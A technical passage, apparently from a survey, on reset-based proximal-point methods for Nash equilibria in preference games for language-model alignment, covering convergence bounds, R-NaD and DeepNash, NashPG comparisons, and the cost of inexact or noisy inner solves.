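Let π̄ be the average of the T policies π_2, …, π_{T+1}. Dividing by T gives

πᵀAπ̄ ≤ τ KL(π‖π_1)/T.

The exploitability of π̄ is the largest value of the left side, so it is at most τ · max KL(π‖π_1)/T, where the maximum is over all opponents π. The opponent that reaches this maximum always gives the response that the starting policy π_1 is least likely to give. For an opponent that always gives response y, the divergence is log(1/π_1(y)) nats, where log is the natural logarithm.

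Suppose τ = 0.1 and the least likely response has probability e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². Bringing the bound down to 0.05 then takes 0.1 × 50/0.05 = 100 outer steps. This probability is not extreme for a language model, since a 50-token response is that unlikely if each token has a probability of about 37%. If the least likely response had 500 tokens with the same probability per token, it would take 1,000 outer steps.

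With τ = 0.1, a response that beats the new policy by 0.05 in every outer step gains at least 0.05/τ = 0.5 nats of log-probability per step. If its log-probability starts at −50 nats, it can do this for at most 100 steps, because log-probability cannot exceed zero.

A game with two responses, a and b, comes close to the bound. If b beats a 70% of the time, the equilibrium is always to answer b. The payoff of b is always 0.2 higher than that of a, so with τ = 0.1 each outer step raises the log-odds of b by 2 nats. If those log-odds start at −50 nats, the two responses become equally likely after 25 steps. Until shortly before then, the policy almost always answers a, and its exploitability is about 0.2. The average policy after 100 steps includes those early policies, so its exploitability is about 0.049, just under the bound of 0.05.

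In this game the last policy is far better than the average, because after 100 steps it almost always answers b. The bound doesn't guarantee this, because it limits only the sum of a response's payoffs over all the outer steps. A response could beat the last policy by a wide margin if it lost to earlier ones. Ordinary mirror descent can therefore have a good average while its current policy circles outwards. Exact outer steps do converge, but the subsequence argument that proves it gives no estimate of how many steps are needed.

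### Why a short KL step can still leave a bad policy

With squared Euclidean distance as the penalty, the optimality condition implies that the new policy's exploitability is at most τ√2 times the Euclidean distance it has just moved. Exact Euclidean steps never get longer, and their squared lengths sum to at most 2, so the last of T steps has length at most √(2/T). The last policy's exploitability is therefore at most 2τ/√T. With τ = 0.1, 16 outer steps guarantee exploitability of at most 0.05 from any starting policy. Abe and colleagues prove a rate of the same order, 1/√T, for general monotone games.

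With KL divergence, the payoff of response y against the new policy is

(Aπ_{t+1})_y = τ[log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)].

Exploitability therefore depends on the largest relative increase in any response's probability. Such an increase adds little to the KL divergence when the response is rare. In the two-response game where b's log-probability starts 50 nats below the other response's, the first outer step multiplies the probability of b by more than seven, but the KL divergence between the old and new models is only about 10⁻²¹. A training curve of the divergence between successive models would look flat, even though b would still beat the new model 70% of the time.

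This is why results for the last policy under KL penalties are mostly asymptotic. In their comparison of methods with repeated resets, Yu and colleagues list only asymptotic guarantees for their own method and for two others that converge exactly. Only the method of Abe and colleagues has a rate, and that rate requires squared Euclidean distance. A rate can still exist in a particular game, as the table for the three-response game shows, but it depends on the payoffs and the equilibrium's probabilities, which nobody knows in advance for a language model.

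### When the equilibrium leaves responses out

Liu and colleagues' support assumption is very strong for language models, although they call it mild and it is weaker than the assumption in some earlier work that log-probability ratios stay bounded throughout training. A standard language model gives positive probability to every string of tokens, so the equilibrium policy would have to do so too. Every response, even a string of random characters, would then have to win exactly half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy.

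A more realistic equilibrium gives most responses zero probability, and may use only one. The two-response game is such a case, and resets converge there. If b starts at a probability of 1%, it reaches 7%, 36%, 80% and 97% after one to four outer steps with τ = 0.1. The first step lowers KL(π⋆‖π_t) by 1.94, of which 0.08 is the length of the step. The remaining 1.86 comes from the equilibrium policy beating the new policy, a term that is zero when the equilibrium has full support. Resets are not necessary in this game, because the payoff difference between b and a is the same against every opponent, so explicit and implicit steps of equal size give identical policies.

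With KL divergence, the general convergence proof fails when the equilibrium gives some responses zero probability. The policies may then approach the boundary of the policy space, where the outer step can leave a policy unchanged even though it is not an equilibrium. For preference games, a different argument proves convergence, provided that the starting policy has full support and each regularized game is solved exactly.

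The argument relies on a theorem by Albert Tucker, which implies that an antisymmetric game always has an equilibrium π⋆ against which every unused response, meaning one to which π⋆ gives zero probability, has a negative payoff. Let −c be the highest of these payoffs. In each outer step, π⋆ beats the new policy by at least c times the total probability that the new policy gives to unused responses. By the exact formula for KL progress, the sum of these margins over all outer steps is at most τ KL(π⋆‖π_1), so the total probability of unused responses must fall to zero.

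The earlier proof still works for the responses that π⋆ uses, because the disturbance from the unused responses has a finite sum. The policies therefore converge to a limit, and every response that π⋆ uses ties against it. If an unused response beat this limit, its probability would eventually grow by at least a fixed factor in every outer step. But the probability of each unused response falls to zero, so none of them beats the limit, and the limit is an equilibrium.

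### Which equilibrium the resets select

A game can have several equilibria, for instance when two responses are paraphrases that the judge treats identically. The key inequality holds for all of them, so no outer step moves the policy further from any equilibrium. The equilibrium that the policy converges to depends on the starting policy.

If at least one equilibrium has full support, the limit is the equilibrium with the smallest KL(π‖π_1), so it is the one closest to the starting policy. This follows from the equality version of the key inequality. Every equilibrium in such a game ties with every response, so each outer step reduces the divergence from all equilibria by the same amount. Adding up the steps gives, for every equilibrium π⋆,

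KL(π⋆‖π_1) = KL(π⋆‖π_∞) + KL(π_∞‖π_1),

and the first term on the right is never negative. The value of τ affects how quickly the policies get there, but not where they end up. Two paraphrases, for example, keep the ratio of probabilities that they had in the starting policy. Resets therefore preserve some information about the original reference, although they no longer penalise distance from it. When every equilibrium leaves out some responses, the reductions can differ between equilibria, and this exact rule need not hold.

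### Responses that the starting policy never gives

A KL outer step multiplies each response's current probability by a positive factor, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero. Liu and colleagues therefore consider only policies whose responses all have positive probability under the starting model. Their equilibrium is for that restricted game, and its 50% guarantee does not cover opponents who use other responses.

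The restriction can make resets harmful. In the three-response game, a starting policy of (0.4, 0, 0.6) never answers b and has an exploitability of 0.18. Without b, the best choice is always a, which beats c 80% of the time, so the policies converge to always answering a. In the full game, b beats that policy 90% of the time, so exploitability rises to 0.4.

Language models give every response a nonzero probability, but training uses a limited number of samples, and a response with probability e⁻⁵⁰ will almost certainly never be among them. An exact outer step with τ = 0.1 could raise that response's log-probability by up to 10 nats, whereas training on samples can raise it only indirectly, through training on similar responses. The theorems assume that the solver has access to the payoff of every response, including those that are never sampled.

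## How do R-NaD and its successors use resets in games?

Researchers used resets to train game-playing programs before applying them to language models. The best-known example is Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the algorithm behind DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego at a human expert level. Later work kept the resets but questioned how R-NaD solves the game between resets.

### Why the reward has to depend on the policy

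Perolat and colleagues arrived at resets in 2020 while studying why self-play cycles. They analysed follow the regularized leader, an algorithm that adds up the past payoffs of each action and plays the policy that maximises the total minus a convex penalty. With negative entropy as the penalty and infinitely small steps, the policy follows the replicator dynamics:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [Q(a) − Σ_b π(b)Q(b)]

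Here Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a, so actions that do better than average gain probability. This is the continuous-time multiplicative weights update, which Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras had already shown to cycle in games with one move per player.

Perolat and colleagues extended that result to games with many moves and hidden information, provided the equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Their proof describes a policy by how much better each action has done so far than one fixed comparison action. In these coordinates, a set of nearby starting policies can change shape but keeps the same volume, because the payoff of an action doesn't depend on how often the player chooses it at that decision. The set can't shrink to a point, so the equilibrium can't attract the policies around it. The trajectories also stay bounded, and bounded motion that preserves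 volume keeps returning close to where it started.

This argument fails if an action's reward depends on the player's own policy, and the reward transformation creates exactly that dependence. If player 1 draws action a₁ from π₁ and player 2 draws a₂ from π₂, the new rewards are

r₁ = r(a₁, a₂) − τ log(π₁(a₁)/π_ref(a₁)) + τ log(π₂(a₂)/π_ref(a₂))

r₂ = −r(a₁, a₂) + τ log(π₁(a₁)/π_ref(a₁)) − τ log(π₂(a₂)/π_ref(a₂))

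Every term of r₁ appears in r₂ with the opposite sign, so the rewards sum to zero for any policies and any reference. When either player's policy differs from the reference, the rewards include a transfer between the players. If player 1 chooses an action that π₁ makes more likely than π_ref does, player 1 loses reward to player 2, and if π₁ makes the action less likely, player 1 gains reward from player 2. On average player 1 loses τ KL(π₁‖π_ref) through these transfers, and the same holds for player 2 with π₂, so the expected rewards are those of the penalised preference game.

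When each player makes one move, the reward adjustments pull the coordinates from the proof towards their values under the reference, at rate τ. The cloud of policies now shrinks, and the policy converges exponentially fast, but to the regularized equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues therefore solved a sequence of transformed games, starting with the uniform policy as the reference and using each solution as the next reference.

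### Payments in games with many moves

In a longer game, each decision transfers reward to or from the player who moves. This weakens the link to the proximal-point method, which depends on a player being unable to influence how much reward the opponent gives up. With many moves, a player can steer towards positions where the opponent has departed far from its reference and therefore gives up more, so the outer step is not exactly a Bregman proximal step. But if all actions have positive probability, the step still leaves a policy unchanged only if that policy is an equilibrium of the unregularized game.

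The 2020 convergence theorem for resets uses a different transformation, which penalizes each player only for its own departures from the reference policy and gives the opponent nothing. The penalty is also divided by the probability that the opponent's moves and chance lead to the position. This removes the opponent's influence on the expected penalty, which becomes a Bregman divergence between whole strategies. But the probability of reaching a given position in a long game can be tiny, and dividing by it makes estimates from sampled games very noisy. Perolat and colleagues therefore considered the zero-sum version better suited to sampling, and DeepNash uses it.

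Their neural network experiments included Leduc poker, where they changed the reference every 75,000 steps. With resets, training converged even under very strong penalties. They saw this as a practical advantage because it makes the method less sensitive to the choice of τ.

### The three stages of R-NaD

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe R-NaD as a loop with three stages:

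1. Transform the reward, using the current reference policy.
2. Run the replicator dynamics on the transformed game until they reach their fixed point, which is the regularized equilibrium.
3. Make the fixed point the new reference and return to the first stage.

The paper illustrates the loop with matching pennies, in which player 1 wins if two coins show the same side and player 2 wins if they differ. At the equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. The example sets τ = 0.2 and starts from a reference that shows heads 99.9% of the time. The table gives the paper's result for the first outer step, and the later rows come from solving the same equations again.

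| outer step | player 1 shows heads | player 2 shows heads | KL divergence from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 5.52 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.263 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.001 |

Player 2 first overshoots because it gains so much from mismatching an opponent who nearly always shows heads. The policies still circle the equilibrium, but each exact solve brings them closer. After three outer steps, both players' probabilities of showing heads are within 0.03 of one half.

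### From replicator dynamics to a neural network

DeepNash approximates the second stage with Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD). A neural network gives each action a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Ordinary policy-gradient methods change the logit of action a in proportion to π(a) times the action's advantage, which is the amount by which its payoff exceeds the policy's average. The probability of a good action therefore rises slowly if the policy rarely chooses it. NeuRD leaves out the factor π(a) and changes each logit in proportion to the action's estimated payoff.

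With one move per player, exact payoffs and a separate logit for every action, one NeuRD step on the transformed reward gives

log μ_{k+1} = log μ_k + η [Aμ_k − τ log(μ_k/π_ref)] + constant.

This is the mirror descent update for the penalised game, written in logarithms. In this simple setting, R-NaD and the inner loop of COMAL take identical steps. They differ once a neural network has to estimate payoffs from samples and one change to its parameters affects many positions.

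### How DeepNash resets its reference

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. A player can arrange the pieces in about 10⁶⁶ ways, too many for the search methods used in poker, which track what the opponent might be holding. DeepNash therefore learns entirely from games against itself, without search or human game records.

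It uses τ = 0.2 and resets the reference policy after a fixed number of learning steps, without waiting for the dynamics to converge. The interval is 10,000 steps early in training and 100,000 later, with a batch of 768 games per step. The new reference is a running average of the network's parameters, to which each step contributes 0.1%, so it lags slightly behind the current policy.

DeepNash changes the reference gradually. During the first half of each interval, it mixes the rewards for the old and new references, and the weight α on the new one rises steadily from 0 to 1. Because the reward adjustments depend on the logarithm of the reference, mixing the rewards is equivalent to penalising distance from the geometric mixture π_new^α · π_old^(1−α). An abrupt reset would bring these adjustments close to zero, since the current policy and the new reference are almost the same, so all the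 predictions of the network that estimates future rewards would suddenly be wrong. Mixing avoids this jump, but it leaves only the second half of the interval for solving the game with the new reference alone.

After training, the policy still occasionally made terrible moves because a softmax never gives an action zero probability. DeepNash also blocks updates that would push a logit outside the range from −2 to 2, so training can't easily make one move more than about e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely as another. An opponent could shuffle pieces back and forth until DeepNash blundered. Perolat and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy with a rule that removes moves with a probability below 3% and rounds the rest, and they filtered out remaining obvious mistakes during play.

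### Results against people and programs

In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and won 42 (84%). That put it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. It also beat eight existing Stratego programs, with win rates between 97.1% and 100%. It played 800 games against each of six programs, but only 30 against each of the other two.

With 50 matches, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate against people runs from about 71% to 92%, which is still clearly expert play. The win rate is weaker evidence that DeepNash is close to an equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues say that computing a best response, and so measuring exploitability, is intractable in Stratego. One of them, the three-time world champion Vincent de Boer, looked for weaknesses in successive versions, but even an expert can miss some. The results also reflect the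 whole system, including the fine-tuning and the filters, so they don't show how much the resets contributed.

### NashPG keeps the resets and changes the solver

Doubts about R-NaD came from smaller games, where researchers can measure exploitability exactly. According to Yu and colleagues, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph et al., 2025) found that R-NaD did worse than policy-gradient methods on benchmark games. This was surprising because R-NaD has a convergence theorem and ordinary policy-gradient methods don't. Yu and colleagues suspected that the problem was NeuRD rather than the resets. Researchers have refined NeuRD much less than policy gradients.

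Their algorithm, Nash Policy Gradient (NashPG), leaves the reward unchanged and subtracts the penalty from the objective that the policy maximises:

expected payoff − τ · average KL(π(·|o)‖π_ref(·|o))

The average is over the observations o that come up in self-play. After K policy-gradient updates, the current policies become the new references. The updates use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far the policy can move on one batch of games. Despite its name, PPO alone doesn't take proximal-point steps, because it computes payoffs from games against the old opponent. The penalty and the delayed resets make NashPG resemble the proximal-point method. NashPG's code differs from a standard implementation of PPO self-play by about 20 lines.

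NashPG has no convergence guarantee. Yu and colleagues name three gaps between it and the version for which they proved convergence:

- Every equilibrium may give some actions zero probability, which their theorem excludes when the penalty is a KL divergence.
- NashPG weights the penalty at each observation by how often both players' policies lead there, so the total is no longer a Bregman divergence between whole strategies.
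- It resets after a finite number of updates, before the inner solve is exact.

R-NaD's guarantee is also limited, because it covers only exact inner solves. Yu and colleagues note that it doesn't carry over to the neural-network implementation. Neither algorithm has a proof that applies to the version people run.

### How the comparison worked

The experiments covered seven games. They ranged in size from Kuhn poker, where a player can distinguish 12 situations, to the naval guessing game Battleship, where a player can distinguish at least 10³⁵. In every game except Kuhn poker, NashPG ran 25 outer steps of 10,000 inner updates each, with τ = 0.2 and five random seeds. Kuhn poker needed only 20 outer steps of 2,500 updates each.

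Of the four rival methods, R-NaD resets its reference and magnetic mirror descent (MMD) keeps the uniform policy as a fixed reference. The other two, Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) and Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), use no reference and repeatedly train a new policy against a mixture of earlier ones. Within each game, all methods used the same network architecture and, where possible, the same training budget.

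In the four games small enough to measure exploitability exactly, NashPG was about as exploitable as the other algorithms in Kuhn poker and matched or beat them in Leduc poker and in hidden-information versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe. R-NaD often did as well early in training but later stopped improving at a worse policy. For the three larger games, Yu and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit each policy. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might find more weaknesses.

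They also played the final policies against each other for 1,024 games per pairing. The table shows NashPG's average payoff and its standard deviation over the five seeds. In Liar's Dice and Battleship, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Payoffs in Texas hold'em are measured in starting stacks of chips.

| opponent | Liar's Dice | two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Battleship |
|---|---|---|---|
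| R-NaD | 0.163 ± 0.041 | 0.104 ± 0.064 | 0.107 ± 0.008 |
| MMD | 0.008 ± 0.035 | 0.111 ± 0.023 | 0.004 ± 0.007 |
| NFSP | 0.119 ± 0.050 | 0.163 ± 0.012 | 0.174 ± 0.017 |
| PSRO | 0.153 ± 0.046 | 0.149 ± 0.015 | 0.092 ± 0.008 |

Against R-NaD, these payoffs correspond to NashPG winning about 58% of games in Liar's Dice and 55% in Battleship. Both methods use resets, so these results aren't evidence for them. The comparison with MMD is more informative because MMD also trains with PPO but never changes its reference. NashPG clearly beat MMD at hold'em, but in the other two games the difference was within one standard deviation of zero. The smaller games provide stronger evidence for resets, since NashPG typically ended up less exploitable than MMD in them.

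An entropy bonus complicates that comparison. Yu and colleagues list a bonus of 0.1 among the hyperparameters for the PPO-based methods. The bonus rewards randomness, so it acts like a penalty for distance from the uniform policy, and resets don't remove it. If NashPG kept the bonus throughout training, its outer steps were moving toward the equilibrium of a slightly different game.

### Why both weak and strong penalties do badly

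Yu and colleagues also varied the penalty strength in Kuhn and Leduc poker. NashPG, R-NaD and MMD all reached their lowest final exploitability at intermediate strengths. When the penalty was too weak, it no longer stabilised training against gradient noise.

With strong regularization, the methods did badly for different reasons. MMD's fixed reference biased its solution, which more training can't fix. NashPG stayed stable at every strength from 0.2 upwards, but its outer steps became so short that the training budget ran out before it got close to the equilibrium, as the calculation for the three-response game would suggest.

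### Putting PPO inside R-NaD

To test their suspicion about NeuRD, Yu and colleagues replaced it with PPO and kept R-NaD's transformed reward and resets. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, PPO could make results worse, but in larger games it closed most of the gap to NashPG, and sometimes all of it. Because the two versions of R-NaD share the same outer loop, the improvement must come from the inner solver, so R-NaD's poor results in these games are not good evidence against resets.

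The comparison doesn't settle whether NeuRD is the weak point at DeepNash's scale, because it allowed each method 250,000 updates, whereas DeepNash trained for up to 7.21 million steps. The version of R-NaD that Yu and colleagues describe also holds the reference fixed between resets, without DeepNash's gradual blending. The reward therefore changes abruptly at each reset, which may have hurt R-NaD's performance. A method that puts the penalty in the policy's objective doesn't have that problem.

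R-NaD remains in use despite these doubts. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses it to train policies on games generated by a learned model of the rules, which reduces the number of real games needed. Holeček and Lisý prefer it to MMD partly for its convergence guarantee and partly because it reportedly needs less tuning for each game. Their method improved sample efficiency early in training across five benchmark games. However, the experiments compare each policy optimiser with and without the learned model, so they measure the benefit of the model rather than of the resets, which are the same in both cases.

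## What does an unfinished inner solve cost?

Most convergence proofs for resets assume that every penalised game is solved exactly, but every implementation stops after a finite number of inner steps, K. DeepNash, for example, resets on a fixed schedule whether or not its policy has settled. The policy spirals outwards if resets come too early, and most of the computation goes into refining intermediate policies if they come too late. The safe range for K depends on the penalty, the step size and the noise in the payoffs.

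### Stopping too early and too late

Take again the game in which one player picks x to minimise xy and the other picks y to maximise it, with equilibrium (0, 0). With a penalty of τ/2 times the squared distance from the reference (x_t, y_t), an inner step is

x′ = x − η[y + τ(x − x_t)]

y′ = y + η[x − τ(y − y_t)].

Let τ = 1 and η = 0.5, and let the reference be (1, 0). The step simplifies to x′ = (x − y + 1)/2 and y′ = (x + y)/2. Starting from the reference, it produces (1, 0.5), (0.75, 0.75), (0.5, 0.75), (0.375, 0.625) and (0.375, 0.5). The exact solution is the step's fixed point, (0.5, 0.5). Rotating or rescaling the plane does not change how the players move, so every later outer step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by the same factor as the first.

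| inner steps per reset (K) | distance multiplied by | total inner steps to cut the distance a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.118 | moves away |
| 2 | 1.061 | moves away |
| 3 | 0.901 | 135 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 60 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 50 |
| 6 | 0.619 | 60 |
| 10 | 0.729 | 150 |
| 20 | 0.707 | 280 |
| exact | 0.707 | – |

With K = 20 the outer step is exact to three decimals, but reaching the same accuracy takes more than five times as much work as with K = 5. K = 5 also makes more progress per outer step than the exact solution, but only by luck, because its inner steps circle (0.5, 0.5) and pass closer to (0, 0) on the way.

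The smallest useful K follows from two opposing effects. Each gradient step overshoots a little, which adds a share η² to the squared distance, or Kη² over K steps. The penalty is zero at the reference and grows as the players leave it, so its effect builds up slowly and removes a share of about τ(Kη)³/3. For short steps, the two balance at

K ≈ √(3/(ητ)).

Here that is 2.4, and K = 3 is indeed the first value that works. A smaller step size or a weaker penalty therefore requires longer intervals between resets.

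Near the equilibrium of the three-response game, the policy rotates in the same way, but more slowly. With the settings of Liu and colleagues, η = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives 10 inner steps. In the exact linearised calculation, resetting after 10 or fewer steps moves the policy away from the equilibrium, and 11 is the smallest number of steps that brings it closer.

### How much error the classical theory allows

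Rockafellar's 1976 paper allows inexact steps. Suppose the computed point z_{t+1} lies within a distance ε_t of the exact proximal step from z_t. For any fixed τ, the points still converge to a solution, if one exists, as long as the sum ε_1 + ε_2 + … is finite. Errors of 1/t² meet this condition, but errors of 1/t do not.

Part of the argument takes one line. An exact step never increases the distance from a solution z⋆, so the triangle inequality gives

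‖z_{t+1} − z⋆‖ ≤ ‖z_t − z⋆‖ + ε_t.

At worst, the errors from unfinished inner solves add up, so if they sum to 0.01, the policy is never more than 0.01 further from z⋆ than it was at the start.

A fixed K can satisfy this condition. In the game xy, K inner steps leave an error equal to 0.707^K times the length of the exact outer step, or 18% for K = 5. The outer steps shrink geometrically, so the errors do too. In games where outer progress is slower, the steps may shrink so slowly that errors equal to a fixed percentage of their length have no finite sum, and K may then have to grow.

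### Why KL divergence needs a different argument

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, and a tiny error in a probability can change the divergence greatly. Suppose the equilibrium gives a response probability 0.3, the exact outer step gives it 10⁻⁶ and the computed policy gives it 10⁻¹². The computed policy differs from the exact step by less than 10⁻⁶ on that response, but the error adds 0.3 × log(10⁶), or about 4.1, to the divergence from the equilibrium.

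Liu and colleagues handle this by keeping all probabilities above a positive floor. They assume, as in their theorem for exact solves, that some equilibrium has the same support as the starting model. They prove that if the KL error of outer step t is at most a constant divided by t⁴, the floor holds and the policies converge to an equilibrium. The bound uses t⁴ because the proof takes the square root of the error, and the resulting terms of order 1/t² have a finite sum. The number of inner steps only has to grow like log t.

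However, the constant is tiny because it shrinks exponentially as the equilibrium's smallest probability falls. For the three-response game with the usual starting policy, it allows an error of about 10⁻²⁴ in the first outer step. At τ = 0.1, the paper's bound on the inner solver would then require more than 5,000 inner steps before the first reset. The theorem proves that inexact solves can work, but it doesn't help in choosing K.

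### Judging the error by the length of the step

A schedule of shrinking errors has another drawback: the errors can't be measured directly, because the exact solution is unknown. In 1999, Solodov and Svaiter proposed a rule that needs only quantities the algorithm can compute. The algorithm computes payoffs at the unfinished solution μ, then uses them to take one full step, of size 1/τ, from the old reference to a point w. It accepts w as the new reference if the distance from μ to w is at most a fixed fraction, below one, of the distance from μ to the old reference. Otherwise it takes more inner steps.

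In the game xy, the point after one inner step fails this test and the point after two passes, with a ratio of 0.63. The corrected point is (0.25, 0.75), at distance 0.79 from the equilibrium. Without the correction, two inner steps increased the distance to 1.06. With three inner steps and a correction, the distance falls to 0.559. At that rate, reducing the distance a hundredfold takes 32 gradient evaluations, compared with 50 for the best K in the table.

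In a paper published in 2000, Solodov and Svaiter extended the rule to Bregman divergences. For a preference game with KL divergence the proof is short. The corrected policy is w ∝ π_t · exp(Aμ/τ), so log w − log π_t equals Aμ/τ plus a constant. Averaging this once over the responses of π⋆ and once over those of μ, and subtracting, gives

KL(π⋆‖π_t) − KL(π⋆‖w) = π⋆ᵀAμ/τ + KL(μ‖π_t) − KL(μ‖w).

The first term on the right is never negative, because an equilibrium policy never loses on average. So if KL(μ‖w) is smaller than KL(μ‖π_t), the new reference is closer to every equilibrium. The argument doesn't require a lower bound on the probabilities or any assumption about support. Both divergences are averages over responses from μ, so an algorithm could estimate them from samples.

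In the three-response game with τ = 0.5, a single full-length inner step already passes the test, with KL(μ‖w) = 0.0025 and KL(μ‖π_t) = 0.0194. The difference, about 0.017, equals how much closer two inner steps brought the policy to the equilibrium in the earlier example. The correction is the second step of mirror-prox, which is safe to take when the test passes.

### Dividing the work between inner and outer steps

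Without a correction step, the computation an inner solve needs depends on how fast the inner steps converge. Liu and colleagues (Theorem 2) bound the convergence factor by 1 − ητ/2 per inner step for η ≤ τ/(τ² + ½).

η is limited because both players move at once. An inner step uses payoffs against the current opponent μ_k, even though the opponent changes to μ_{k+1} in the same step. The proof splits the resulting error into two parts. Half of the penalty's pull towards the solution offsets the first part, so the factor is 1 − ητ/2 rather than 1 − ητ. The second part is proportional to η/(2τ), and η must be small enough for the remaining terms to offset it.

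The table combines the theorem's result for the longest permitted step with the number of exact outer steps needed to reduce KL divergence a hundredfold near the equilibrium of the three-response game.

| τ | longest η | inner steps to cut the inner error a hundredfold | exact outer steps | total inner steps | lowest total with the best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 12 | 108 | 1,296 | 520 (K = 4) |
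| 0.5 | 0.667 | 26 | 29 | 754 | 304 (K = 8) |
| 0.1 | 0.196 | 468 | 3 | 1,404 | 234 (K = 78) |

The fifth column is the product of the third and fourth, and the last comes from following the linearised inner steps directly. If every solve runs for as long as the theorem requires, the middle value of τ needs the least computation. A stronger penalty makes each solve easier but requires more resets, and a weaker one does the opposite.

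The best K reduces the total by 60% or more, and the weakest penalty then has the smallest total. The theorem covers every preference game, so it is conservative for this one. But the best K depends on how fast the game rotates, which nobody knows in advance for a language model, and the shortest interval that makes any progress at τ = 0.1 is about a dozen steps. Running somewhat too many inner steps wastes computation but reduces the risk of running too few, which can prevent convergence.

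### A rate for the current policy

Abe and colleagues quantified this trade-off with a convergence rate. In adaptively perturbed mirror descent, each player follows the gradient of its payoff minus τ times the gradient of a distance from the reference. A second distance limits how far each inner step can move. After K inner steps, the current policy becomes the reference. If both distances are KL divergences, the updates in a preference game are the same as in COMAL's inner loop. The rate, however, applies when both are half the squared Euclidean distance, which makes the method a form of gradient ascent.

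Let T be the total number of inner steps across all resets and N = T/K the number of outer steps. The proof has three parts:

1. K inner steps multiply the squared distance from the exact solution by at most (1 − ητ/2)^K.
2. The exploitability of the new policy is at most a constant times the length of the exact outer step, plus a constant times the remaining inner error.
3. After N outer steps, the length of the exact outer step is at most a constant divided by √N.

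Unfinished solves could cause problems in the third part because their errors accumulate over the outer steps. Choosing K proportional to ln T reduces each inner error to less than 1/T³ of the length of its outer step, so the total error stays negligible. Exploitability is then of order 1/√N, and since N is proportional to T/ln T, the current policy's exploitability after T steps is at most of order ln T/√T. The step size can stay constant, provided it is below 2τ/(3τ² + 8L²), where L measures how quickly the payoffs change with the policies.

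Because of the logarithm, near-exact solves add little computation in the long run, but the constants are large. For the three-response game with τ = 0.5, the formal theorem's bound guarantees an exploitability below 0.05 only after about two trillion inner steps. In the calculation for the same game with KL divergence, a few hundred steps were enough to reduce the divergence a hundredfold, so the theorem is useful for showing how the required computation grows.

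The rate does not carry over to KL penalties. The inner solve still converges geometrically, but the second part of the proof fails because a short KL step does not guarantee low exploitability.

### What noisy payoffs do to the rate

In practice, algorithms estimate payoffs from samples, which Abe and colleagues model by adding independent, zero-mean noise with bounded variance to every gradient. With a constant step size, the policy would keep fluctuating around the solution, so they decrease the step size within each outer step and restart it at every reset. The expected squared error after K inner steps then falls only as (ln K)/K, rather than exponentially as it does without noise.

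Resets therefore have to be much further apart. Abe and colleagues choose an interval K of order T^(4/5), which leaves only about T^(1/5) outer steps. If T is a million inner steps and the constants are one, there are 16 resets about 63,000 steps apart. With this schedule, expected exploitability is at most of order ln T/T^(1/10).

This rate is extremely slow. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many steps. With the logarithm included and the constant set to one, the bound rises until T reaches about 22,000, then falls to 1 after about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps and to 0.1 after about 10²⁸. Exploitability in a preference game never exceeds 0.5, so the bound is vacuous for any realistic amount of training. Still, earlier results for methods of this kind with noisy gradients mostly gave no rate at all, and the method may converge much faster than the bound guarantees.

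*Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2024) later improved both rates by changing the payoff perturbation, reaching 1/T with exact gradients and 1/T^(1/7) with noisy ones, up to logarithmic factors. With noisy gradients, a tenfold improvement then takes about 10⁷ times as many steps, down from 10¹⁰.

*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a faster rate for a related problem: T^(−1/4), again up to logarithmic factors. The rates are not directly comparable because players in that problem see only the payoff of the strategy they chose, not a noisy version of the whole gradient. The algorithm also plays strategies close to a running average of earlier ones, which is easy to compute for a list of probabilities but impractical for language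 models.

### How resets performed under noise

The experimental results of Abe and colleagues appear much better than their bound for the noisy case would suggest. They averaged results over 100 runs of three-player games in which each player faces both others at once. The games were either a biased version of rock-paper-scissors or had random payoffs with 10 or 50 actions. With exact gradients, the method came closer to equilibrium than multiplicative weights and its optimistic variant, which extrapolates from the last two gradients. The squared Euclidean version converged fastest and did about as well as optimistic gradient descent.

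All the versions with resets did far better than optimistic gradient descent when every gradient entry had Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. They used shorter inner steps than before and reset up to ten times less often. These games are tiny compared with language generation, and the noise affects every action equally, so the experiment does not cover cases where sampling misses some actions.

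Abe and colleagues also varied the reset interval K in rock-paper-scissors from 10 to 10,000. Shorter intervals gave faster convergence until they became too short. With exact gradients, the method failed to converge at K = 10, although K = 20 had worked in the main experiments. The threshold is similar in the game xy, where resets begin to help at K = 19 with the same step size and penalty, η = τ = 0.1. With noisy gradients, even K = 100 was too short. The noisy runs used a step size ten times smaller, which alone raises the threshold in xy to about 55, and the noise evidently raised it further.

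Liu and colleagues also ran COMAL on the three-response game with sampled preferences instead of exact payoffs, and it behaved the same way. They drew enough samples in each iteration to make the noise negligible, so the result does not show how COMAL performs with small batches.

### Responses that sampling never finds

Averaging over more inner steps reduces random noise, but it can't supply information about responses the policy never generates. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that this can be a serious problem for INPO, which keeps its reference fixed and learns only from responses sampled from its current policy.

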